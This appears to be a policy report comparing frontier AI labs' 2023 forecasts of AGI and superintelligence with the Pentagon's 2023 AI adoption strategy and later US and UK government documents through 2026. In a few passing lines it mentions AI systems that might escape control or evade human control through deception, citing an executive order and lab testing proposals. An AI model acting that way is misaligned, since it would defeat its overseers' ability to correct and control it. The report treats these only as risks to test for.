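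Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. *AISN 14*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, describes it as general intelligence with far greater ability than people have, and compares the gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its July post that it chose the term "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. A superintelligent system would also count as an AGI, so anyone who gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance by 2030 has to give AGI at least 20 percent. But an AGI need not be superintelligent, so we can infer little from Legg's 50 percent estimate for AGI about when he expected superintelligence.

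Helping with biological weapons is a much narrower ability. A model could have it and still be poor at spreadsheets, and the Pentagon would have to worry about it even if the department never adopted AI, because someone else could use the model. An adoption strategy is a more natural place to discuss AI that can do a planner's job than to discuss a biological threat, which other parts of the department handle.

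The weakest claim is the one Amodei made to Patel, that a model could pass for an educated person in conversation. Patel asked how such a model could still not replace people at work, and Amodei gave two reasons. First, an AI lab needs something that speeds up its best experts, and a model that is better than an average person at every task may not do that. Second, he said, "frictions" slow any organization down. A chatbot might in principle be able to do a customer service department's job, but fitting it into the way the department works takes time.

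This second reason favors the strategy, since reducing such frictions is much of what it tries to do. The labs' predictions are therefore a reason to add to the strategy's program rather than drop it.

### How Amodei reached two or three years

In his testimony, Amodei offered a rough way to measure an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the training methods. He also gave a growth rate for each, so readers can calculate how much growth in power his "two or three years" implied.

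| | Slow end of his range | Fast end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, growth per year | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| Speed of chips, growth per year | 1.4-fold (doubling every two years) | 2-fold |
| Training methods, growth per year | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Combined, one year | 5.7-fold | 20-fold |
| Combined, two years | 32-fold | 400-fold |
| Combined, three years | About 180-fold | 8,000-fold |

These figures measure a model's inputs, and a model with 400 times the input isn't 400 times as useful. Amodei told Patel that published scaling curves had already begun to bend, and that practical performance seemed to rise in a fairly straight line as the inputs multiplied.

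He also explained why it's hard to say when a particular skill will appear. Developers can predict a model's average error very accurately, but a specific ability, such as arithmetic, can appear suddenly. He compared this to knowing the climate without knowing the day's weather. Developers can sometimes detect progress earlier by measuring the model's probability of producing the right answer, which may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts to get sums right.

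His biology forecast used similar reasoning. The models of 2023 sometimes supplied a difficult piece of knowledge and sometimes made one up, and older models did worse. An improvement like this can matter more than it seems when a job has many steps. A model that gets each step of a ten-step technical job right 80 percent of the time completes the whole job about 11 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time. A tester who counted only complete successes would think the model had suddenly become competent.

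The argument depended on the trend continuing for two or three more years. Amodei thought a sudden halt very unlikely, but he named possible causes, including a shortage of training data or computing power. He also told Patel that he distrusted precise mathematical predictions about AI's effects and expected it all to be "a mess."

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers available to the strategy's drafters gave much later dates than the labs did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among a small group who had also answered an earlier survey, the combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change wasn't statistically significant.

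The research group AI Impacts ran another survey in 2022, the most recent of these surveys available when reviewers cleared the strategy. The group first reported a 50 percent date of 2059 and later recalculated it as 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which appeared two months after the strategy's launch, reports that the 2023 edition gave an earlier date, 2047.

| AI Impacts survey | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by |
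|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

These dates are for "high-level machine intelligence," which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is far more demanding than Legg's definition of AGI, and probably more demanding than OpenAI's standard of expert skill in most domains. Some of the gap between the surveys' dates and the labs' therefore comes from the definitions, since a researcher could have given AI Impacts a date of 2060 and still agreed with Legg about 2028.

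Researchers' answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that AI optimists are overrepresented in the sample. In the 2023 survey, the date by which researchers gave a related milestone, the full automation of labor, a 50 percent chance was 48 years earlier than it had been a year before. A median date that moves that much in a year is a poor basis for a long-term plan.

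For a military planner, the 10 percent dates matter more than the medians. The 2022 survey implied a one in ten chance of AI better than people at everything by 2029, six years after the strategy was being drafted. A drafter in June 2023 could reasonably have thought such AI was decades away, but defense departments routinely prepare for events less likely than one in ten. The surveys gave the drafters a good reason not to base the whole strategy on the labs' dates, but didn't justify leaving out a contingency plan.

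### Reasons to discount the labs

The labs had a commercial interest in these predictions. A company can raise money and hire more easily if people believe it may soon build the most important technology in history, and OpenAI's July post ended by inviting applications. Amodei expected spending on the largest models to grow about a hundredfold, and that money would have to come from people who believed in the technology.

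Several of the statements also work against the companies' interests. Amodei told the Senate that strict safety tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development," and that this might be necessary. A company that only wanted to sell more AI would be unlikely to volunteer that. But a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Patel cited GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld because of possible misuse and that now looks harmless. Amodei, who had worked on it, replied that OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and had wanted to establish a habit of caution. He accepted that people judge such warnings partly by whether they think the organization produces hype.

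Legg's forecast is the hardest to explain as marketing. He told Patel that he had formed his view around 2001, years before DeepMind existed, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He reasoned that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, giving researchers a strong incentive to find methods that could use them. He expected that during the 2020s they would start training models on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

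In 2011 he also published a full probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI, which Patel read back to him. It was log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, and had a mean of 2028 and a mode (the single likeliest date) of 2025. This makes it possible to check whether he had become more optimistic by 2023. A log-normal distribution has two parameters, μ and σ. Its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2) and its mode is e^(μ − σ²). Counting in years from the start of 2011, the mean is 17 and the mode is 14, so:

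- Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 17 ÷ 14, and σ is about 0.36.
- The curve then gives a 63 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028.
- It gives a 27 percent chance of AGI by October 2023, which hadn't happened.
- Removing that 27 percent leaves a chance of (0.63 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27), or about 50 percent, by the end of 2028.

The forecast Legg gave Patel in 2023 is almost exactly what his 2011 forecast implied after nearly 13 years without AGI. The match is partly luck, because it depends on how one counts the years, and at the start of 2028 the figure would be only about 41 percent. Still, the match suggests that neither the excitement over ChatGPT nor DeepMind's position inside Google had changed his estimate much.

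But his long-standing belief doesn't make him neutral. People who think AGI is close are most likely to found companies to build it, so the heads of those companies will tend to expect it soon even if they are all honest. The seven statements also didn't come from independent observers. Amodei had worked at OpenAI, and Legg had known him since about 2005. All three labs relied on much the same trends in data and computing power, so if those trends had broken down, all seven predictions would have become less likely to come true.

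Vague wording is another reason for doubt. The word "conceivable" in OpenAI's May post makes its claim so weak that almost no outcome could prove it wrong, although The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* accused the company of overconfidence in a critique of the post. When Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, some experts made a similar complaint, calling the concept too vague and the timing too uncertain to evaluate, according to Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*.

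Legg had at least proposed a test for AGI. He would give a system a very broad set of tasks that people can do and compare its scores with theirs. If it passed, he would invite critics to look for any ordinary mental task on which it fell short. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would accept that AGI had probably arrived. People could still disagree about how hard the critics have to try.

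The best-known technical dissenter was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of the neural networks used in modern AI. He argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence however large they became, because they lacked lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. Meta was building language models too, so commercial interest doesn't easily explain his view.

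Legg accepted much of this. He told Patel that models had nothing like the human ability to learn a specific fact quickly and remember it the next day, and that fixing this would probably take a new design as well as a larger model. He also thought that real creativity would require models to search through possibilities, as DeepMind's Go-playing program did. Amodei agreed that models don't learn how to move around in the world. Legg and Amodei differed from LeCun mainly over how hard the missing parts would be to add. Legg saw "relatively clear paths forward" and no big obstacles, while LeCun expected researchers to need a different approach.

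This disagreement matters more for the Pentagon's robots and autonomous vehicles than for its headquarters work. If LeCun was right about the physical world, those machines would improve slowly. But staff officers work largely with documents, messages and databases, so a system trained mostly on text could change their work well before it could drive a truck across a battlefield.

### The predictions in late 2026

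Most of the deadlines are still in the future as of October 2026.

| Prediction | Deadline | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: human level at most intellectual tasks | March 2033 | Open |
| Hassabis: very capable, very general systems | "Next few years" | Probably met, but vague |
| Hassabis: AGI | May 2033 | Open |
| OpenAI: above expert skill in most domains | May 2033 | Open |
| OpenAI: superintelligence | End of the decade | Open |
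| Amodei: all the missing knowledge for a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | Too conditional to judge from public events |
| Amodei: extraordinary insights across science and engineering | July 2025 to July 2026 | Too vague to judge |
| Amodei: an hour's talk like an educated person's | August 2025 to August 2026 | Largely met |
| Legg: AGI, 50 percent chance | End of 2028 | Open |

Amodei's prediction about conversation has held up best. By 2026 a user could discuss almost any school or university subject with a leading chatbot for an hour and rarely run into the gaps that were obvious in 2023. A determined questioner could still find mistakes that an educated person wouldn't make, and Amodei never said how strictly to judge the conversation. In a second interview about three years after the first, he told Patel that the technology had improved "about as I expected," give or take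 a year or two, although he hadn't foreseen how well it would write code. He was judging his own forecast, so his assessment deserves some caution.

His biology warning is much harder to judge. The absence of an AI-assisted attack doesn't refute it, because he was describing what models could do without safeguards, and developers have added safeguards. To settle the question, someone would have to test an unprotected model with experts who know the missing steps, and then publish the results, which would itself be risky. He also suspected that models might become dangerous in cybersecurity, where the signs are more public. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hassabis called Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, "a good warning shot across the bow" after it caught governments and businesses unprepared.

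Hassabis's forecast has shifted. His 2023 remark implied AGI by 2033 at the latest. In December 2025 he said that AI was "definitely not there now" and that AGI was five to ten years away, or as late as 2035, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). Less than six months later, he said that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now thought 2029 possible. He also told Axios that he had deliberately chosen some provocative terms to get governments and economists to prepare, which makes his forecasts harder to take at face value, even if he believes them.

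Legg still gives a 50 percent chance by 2028 of what he now calls "minimal AGI," an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. This is close to his 2023 definition. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. At the end of 2025, his 2011 curve would have given only about a 35 percent chance by the end of 2028, so keeping the figure at 50 percent means he had become more optimistic than the curve.

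OpenAI's superintelligence prediction has at least three years left to run, and its four-year deadline for learning to control such a system falls in July 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The decision is evidence about OpenAI's priorities but doesn't show whether superintelligence is close.

None of the seven statements has clearly failed, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because most of the speakers gave themselves about a decade or used words such as "could." Legg gave a percentage, but even that carries little risk of a bad score. One common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so his 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. The forecast is still useful to a planner, because it implies that preparing for only one of the two outcomes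 would be a mistake.

### How the strategy compares

The strategy can't be scored for accuracy because it gives no date by which AI will be able to do anything. It can still be compared with the labs' statements in terms of what each led readers to expect, over what period, and what each recommended doing about it.

| | The strategy | The labs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability expected | No stated level; tools that help people decide | From an educated person's conversation up to superintelligence |
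| Time span | No end date; yearly reviews | Two to ten years |
| What to prepare | Data, computing infrastructure, skills, faster purchasing | Tests for dangerous abilities, security for models, research on control, international oversight |

In July 2023, Amodei told senators to prepare for systems whose skills would grow quickly across many sciences at once. About seven weeks later, Martell described AI to a House subcommittee as a collection of separate applications. Martell meant AI already in use, while Amodei was talking about the newest models and what their successors might be able to do.

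The labs' dates fell within the period the Pentagon was about to budget for. Amodei's two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026, a period mostly in fiscal year 2026. The five-year funding plan that began with the fiscal 2026 budget ran to September 2030, which covers Legg's 2028 and nearly all of OpenAI's "this decade." Officials who gave these statements even a modest chance of being right therefore had a practical reason to consider them in 2023, although they could have left the ten-year predictions for later.

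The labs and the strategy recommended different preparations partly because they had different audiences. The labs were mostly addressing governments as regulators. The CDAO had no power to license models or set up an international inspectorate, but it did have power over testing inside the department. Amodei wanted developers to check new models at regular points during training for abilities that could help with weapons and for the ability to escape control. A department that bought a general model could put it through the strategy's assurance process without ever learning what else the model could do.

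Anthropic's March statement also shows that an organization can work in short cycles and still plan ahead. The company described its research plans as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more, much as the strategy's agile approach recommends. But it also set out three scenarios for how hard AI might be to make safe, and said what it would do in each. It planned to promise publicly that it would develop models past a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. The strategy has no capability trigger of this kind, and could have included one without accepting Anthropic's dates.

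## How other government documents treated advanced AI

The strategy may leave out general capability simply because official documents usually do, since governments can't publish forecasts as freely as companies can. One way to test this is to ask whether other official documents mention general capability, give a time span for it, set out scenarios, and tie an action to some level of capability.

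### Two earlier American reports

The Pentagon had sponsored advice on AGI more than six years before it released the strategy. In January 2017 its research office received *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON described AGI as a small field that seeks to build machines that can do any task a person might do. It said the department's investment in AGI "should be modest" because the field wasn't advancing quickly, and it thought using AI to augment people was much more promising. JASON also traced public fears of AI to dire predictions about this "one small area of research," according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

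According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017), JASON also associated AGI with a system's ability to set its own goals, and wrote that existing weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" toward that. But a system can do many kinds of work on instruction without having goals of its own. GPT-4 was the clearest example in 2023. It came from deep learning, which JASON had listed among the fastest-moving areas of AI, rather than from the small AGI field. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-4, in June 2017, five months after JASON's report. JASON's judgment of the AGI field was reasonable at the time, but it was a poor guide to when broad abilities would appear.

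Some of JASON's other advice has aged better. JASON advised the department to have a group of knowledgeable staff track the most rapidly advancing areas of AI, a job the strategy gave to nobody. It also considered whether machines would replace people, a question the strategy's workforce goal does not address. It called the displacement of soldiers' jobs "a benefit, not an economic or social harm."

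The term AGI wasn't unusual in Washington. An October 2016 White House report discussed "General AI" and recommended research on longer-term capabilities, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. A January 2021 draft of the commission's final report includes a passage on AGI. The drafters called breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed" but urged the country to keep working toward more humanlike systems. They cited the research paper that introduced GPT-3 and admitted that few people five years earlier would have predicted such progress in language.

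*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, keeps the admission that experts had failed to foresee GPT-3 five years ahead. That failure gave the commission little reason to be confident about the next twenty years, which casts doubt on the draft's estimate of decades.

The commission, which approved its final report in March 2021, wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). Hicks cited this goal at the strategy's launch. For the Pentagon, NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines being AI-ready as giving the forces basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. A department could meet that standard in 2025 with the AI of 2021, so the date is a deadline for the organization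 rather than a forecast of AI capability.

The commission came closer to a dated prediction when, according to VentureBeat, it recommended that the intelligence agencies seek to fully automate many tasks by 2030, though these could be simple tasks such as sorting messages. In war, the commission expected that AI would often "complement, rather than supplant" people. But it also wanted the military's operational concepts to allow for people delegating increasingly complex tasks to AI, and the strategy makes no such allowance.

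The two documents also differ on data. The commission considered talent the most essential requirement for AI, as Martell did in the hierarchy he showed Congress in March 2023. It also wrote in its draft that new training methods were making AI systems less dependent on vast datasets and better able to handle tasks "beyond their original scope." Anyone who accepted this in 2023 would have had less reason to put data at the base of the strategy's pyramid.

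Several former commission staff members had changed their emphasis by 2024. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) describe three broad trends leading toward AGI, a subject they had followed since the commission's early days. The title presents AGI's arrival as certain, whereas the 2021 draft had stated that it was not guaranteed.

### The week of the launch

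President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days before Hicks unveiled the strategy. It was mainly about the safety of AI across the economy, and it introduced the legal term "dual-use foundation model." This meant a model that:

- had learned from broad data, usually without people labeling it
- had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts
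- was useful in a wide range of contexts
- performed well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or would do so after easy modification

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order's definition is broader than any description of AI in the strategy, but it doesn't require general capability, because a model could meet it and still be worse than a skilled person at most jobs.

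Biden's executive order also based a reporting requirement on computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its safety tests and how it protected the model from theft. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's general threshold. The order therefore prepared for models larger than any yet released. The chip growth rates that Amodei gave the Senate in July imply that training runs would grow between 2.8-fold and 10-fold a year, so a company would need about 8 to 19 months to grow its training runs fivefold. Biden could set such a threshold without accepting any forecast of AGI or saying when a company would reach it.

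But a computing threshold can miss capable models. If training methods kept improving at Amodei's estimated rate for three years, a company could match a model trained at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and wouldn't have to report anything.

The order also directed the Pentagon to run a pilot project using AI, "such as large-language models," to find and fix weaknesses in government software. The department's strategy, published the same week, does not use the term "large language models."

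In Britain, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in late October. It describes five scenarios for 2030:

- *Unpredictable Advanced AI*: highly capable open-source models spread and cause harm through misuse and accidents.
- *AI Disrupts the Workforce*: narrow but capable systems automate enough work to provoke a public backlash.
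- *AI "Wild West"*: many moderately capable systems are in use, and the authorities struggle to contain their misuse.
- *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*: a company releases a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim.
- *AI Disappoints*: the technology improves only somewhat, and people find it less useful than they had hoped.

The office presented these scenarios as plausible futures for testing policies, not as predictions. An Army supply command could test its own plans against them. A plan to retrain clerks as data stewards would work well if AI disappoints, but in the workforce scenario, the command might have no jobs for them by the time they finish training. If a company had a credible AGI, the command would have to decide which orders a person still needs to approve. Working through these cases takes a few days of staff time and doesn't require anyone to predict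 when AI will reach a given capability.

On 1 November, the day before the strategy's launch, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The governments defined frontier AI mainly as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and recognized its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They gave no dates or scenarios, and the testing and transparency they called for don't depend on a model reaching any particular level of capability.

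In the week that Hicks released the strategy, the US government issued or signed two documents on powerful general-purpose models. The timing is less damning because reviewers had cleared the strategy in June. But officials preparing the executive order and the summit worked on the subject throughout the summer, and the Pentagon could have learned from them before November.

### The 2024 memorandum

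Biden's order also required a document about AI in national security, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes. The White House issued this document, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 October 2024. The R Street Institute calls it the first such memorandum on AI. It is the closest match to the Pentagon's strategy because it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies orders about how to adopt AI.

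On a call with reporters, a senior official said the administration's premise was that the capabilities produced by "the transformer and large language model revolution" were poised to shape military and intelligence competition, according to the White House transcript. The Pentagon's strategy does not single out any kind of AI in this way.

The memorandum says that certainty about technological change is impossible, but argues that the causes of recent progress "show little sign of abating." It lists these causes as better algorithms, more efficient chips, greater investment and larger training datasets, which overlap heavily with the trends that the frontier labs had cited in 2023. It concludes from these trends that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose." This prediction is more specific than the strategy's remark about nonlinear evolution, which does not indicate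 a direction.

Other government documents also predicted that general models would replace many separate tools. The White House wrote that systems built around "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability" might do better at many jobs that agencies had previously given to "individual bespoke tools." For the supply command, that could mean one system that forecasts shortages, drafts orders and answers questions about the records. Under the strategy's adopt-buy-create order, the command would probably have looked for a separate product for each of these three tasks.

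This belief about general models led to different instructions:

| Subject | The strategy | The memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | Each office starts from its own problem | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies take steps toward joint purchases of general-purpose systems |
| Computing | Components invest in separately run infrastructure that can connect | Agencies consider large-scale AI when planning facilities, and build for frontier models where appropriate |
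| Testing | Check that a product does its stated job | Also test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and for malicious behavior of their own |
| Watching the industry | Nobody in the feedback loop has the job | The Pentagon and the intelligence director's office regularly talk to companies about emerging capabilities |
| Data quality | The base of the pyramid | One of several safeguards for high-impact uses |

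The testing orders gave the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek early tests of at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated. Its testers were to check, among other things, whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. Energy Department staff had to become able to complete a first check for nuclear risks within 30 days of receiving a model. By the criteria in the first section's table, these checks for abilities that nobody had asked for are evidence that the drafters left room for general capability.

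The memorandum still doesn't mention AGI or say when AI might reach human level. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks. Some model will always meet that definition, which keeps it current but makes it a poor trigger for action based on capability. If an agency finds that a model could significantly harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute must tell the company that made it, but the memorandum doesn't require the Pentagon to reconsider its staffing or plans in response to any test result.

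Officials were also cautious about current models. When a reporter on the call asked about AI products that invent facts, the officials said agencies would have to approve each system for its purpose and were starting with pilots and experiments. Martell would probably have agreed. The memorandum differs from the strategy mainly in its expectations for later models.

Some of that difference is due to timing. The later document's drafters had 16 months more evidence than the strategy's reviewers in June 2023, including OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Another year of progress made it easier to write that progress showed little sign of slowing.

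### Documents with different jobs

| Document | How it describes general AI | Time span | Scenarios | Action tied to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON's recommendations, 2017 | AGI, a small field that isn't advancing quickly | None | None | None |
| National Security Commission, 2021 | More general AI, with breakthroughs "decades away" in the draft | Automate many intelligence tasks by 2030 | None in the warfare chapter | Deadlines for readiness instead |
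| The strategy, 2023 | No mention | None | None | None |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Dual-use foundation models | None | None | Reports to government above 10^26 operations |
| UK scenarios, 2023 | From modest tools to a claimed AGI | To 2030 | Five | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Highly capable general-purpose models | None | None | None |
| The memorandum, 2024 | Increasingly general-purpose systems | None | None in the public text | A warning to the developer of a dangerous model |

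The strategy doesn't mention AGI, which was normal for a document that officials must carry out. The executive order and the memorandum don't use the term either, and the White House left it out of the AI Action Plan in July 2025. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an essay published by the Center for a New American Security, praised that omission, arguing that AGI has no clear definition. Advisory bodies are freer to use the term because nobody has to carry out their recommendations. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported.

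The strategy doesn't discuss general-purpose models, and this omission is harder to explain as normal for a government document. The order, the declaration and the memorandum all discuss such models without calling them AGI, so the strategy could have done the same.

Differences in purpose explain most of the contrast between the strategy and the three documents from the autumn of 2023. The strategy is an adoption plan and doesn't regulate companies, so it didn't need a reporting threshold. Writing about alternative futures is routine for a foresight office but unusual in a Pentagon directive. Diplomats seeking agreement among 28 countries can describe a danger without having to buy anything.

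The two documents that deal with defense adoption differ. The commission's chapter on warfare mostly resembles the strategy. It treats AI as something to spread through an existing force, leaves people in charge, and measures success by how ready the organization is. If the chapter is typical of advice on military AI before ChatGPT, the strategy followed the usual approach, as did the department's 2018 strategy. The memorandum departs from that approach and changes adoption itself: what to buy, what to build and whom to watch.

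The belief that models were becoming more general changed several of the memorandum's instructions. The strategy therefore probably either didn't assume this in mid-2023 or didn't assume it firmly enough for it to affect the instructions. The memorandum can't establish which, because it is a single document, written later and by more senior officials. It does show that an adoption directive can cover general-purpose models, so the format doesn't explain why the strategy left them out.

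### What became of the documents

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting requirement after less than 15 months. The revocation did not itself cancel the 2024 memorandum, but three days later Trump ordered a review of everything officials had done under the old order, including the memorandum. Some of the memorandum's definitions also refer to the revoked order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

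The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and JASON and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence only gave advice. The commission closed in October 2021. The Pentagon, by then called the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy in January 2026.

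## How the strategy's assumptions fared from 2024 to 2026

By late 2026 there were three years of events to compare with the strategy. Five of its assumptions are concrete enough to test:

- Short cycles, with measures that the department set for itself, would carry the plan out.
- Poor data would limit AI.
- Industry would lead, and the department would adopt its products.
- AI would inform decisions that people make.
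- Commercial AI was something to buy, and a new model would not in itself change the military situation.

An assumption can fail without having been unreasonable in 2023, so what the drafters could have known is a separate question from what happened.

### Guidance, indicators and reviews

The strategy left the CDAO to produce implementation guidance, performance indicators and yearly reviews. The CDAO emailed the guidance to data leaders across the department in March 2024, four months after the launch. (A letter from the office gives the year as 2023, almost certainly by mistake.)

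In June 2024 the guidance for carrying out the strategy was still a draft, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). The CDAO objected that the guidance didn't need a formal signature because the strategy already had one. It later supplied a final version, and the inspector general closed the recommendation that November. Meanwhile, representatives of 44 defense organizations had met twice to work out how to measure progress. They were due to report at the end of September 2024 and annually after that.

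*Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for scheduled reviews and performance indicators. GAO later accepted the March 2024 guidance as meeting both requests. But the guidance only describes how the department would review the strategy and choose indicators. Neither GAO nor the inspector general reports a completed review or a value for any indicator. The department may have done this work internally, but outsiders can't check it.

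Other documents were even later. Hicks wanted a charter for the CDAO by June 2022, but the office did not issue one until November 2024. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they expected to finish a companion document defining each office's responsibilities by April 2027. The delays left responsibilities unclear. The DoD Inspector General found that the CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed over what "digital infrastructure" meant, and that both worried their responsibilities overlapped.

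GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), released two days after reviewers cleared the strategy, also recommended department-wide guidance on buying AI. In May 2025, a planned appendix to the strategy, meant to help offices choose AI products, was still in internal review. The Army, Navy and Air Force were waiting for the CDAO before updating their own guidance.

Responsible AI, the top of the strategy's pyramid, was understaffed. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which summarizes a GAO report from that October. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its June 2022 Responsible AI plan. The council where components share lessons on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025,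 partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI.

The software itself came much faster. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described building an AI agent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division in a tent at Fort Campbell. He said the agent, a program that uses a model to carry out several steps of a task on its own, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the Army also took less than three months to build a chatbot that helps recruiters with policy questions. Both projects closely follow the strategy's agile approach, with developers working next to users.

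The approach also depends on offices learning from each other, and the evidence on that is less favorable. After reviewing 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, GAO recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from them systematically. Short cycles worked for small tools but helped little with documents that many offices had to agree on.

### Chat models and "stranded" data

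On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The site started with a version of Google's Gemini for unclassified work, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). A month later, an official said more than 800,000 people had used the site, as reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

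The department had not cleaned up its data first, and for much of this work it didn't have to. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) explains that users can upload their own files, and the software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. A supply officer who wants a summary of a 90-page regulation needs only that one file to be correct. The strategy's statement that "all" AI capabilities require trusted, high-quality data was therefore too broad.

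But data remained an obstacle to other uses. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, complained that "too much of our data is stranded" in separate programs and databases, hidden from the people who could use it, as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued that month gave components 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data, which the department had first ordered in May 2021. It also required anyone who refused a CDAO request for data to justify the refusal within seven days.

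Hegseth's complaint was mainly about access. He was describing failures of the "visible" and "accessible" goals in VAULTIS, which a better model doesn't fix.

Data quality also remained a problem for some uses. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies, handles roughly 13 billion transactions. In October 2026 its chief information officer said the agency was trying to establish a single authoritative source for its data and correct inconsistent practices, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The agency wants to predict shortages of parts that can take two to five years to obtain. If its records show 500 pumps in stock when there are only 50, the forecast will miss the shortage, and a more capable model won't necessarily detect the error.

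In the same report, Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's deputy head, gives the opposite view. He explained that the department designed GenAI.mil to bring models to existing data and help people use repositories they previously couldn't use effectively. Under this approach, the model comes first and the use of data improves afterward. Poor data therefore limited forecasting from internal records, much as the strategy claimed, but didn't prevent the wide use of general models.

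### Buying from the frontier labs

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. These ceilings total $800 million, but they don't show how much the department spent. The contracts broadly match the strategy, which called for the department to buy and adapt models developed by companies.

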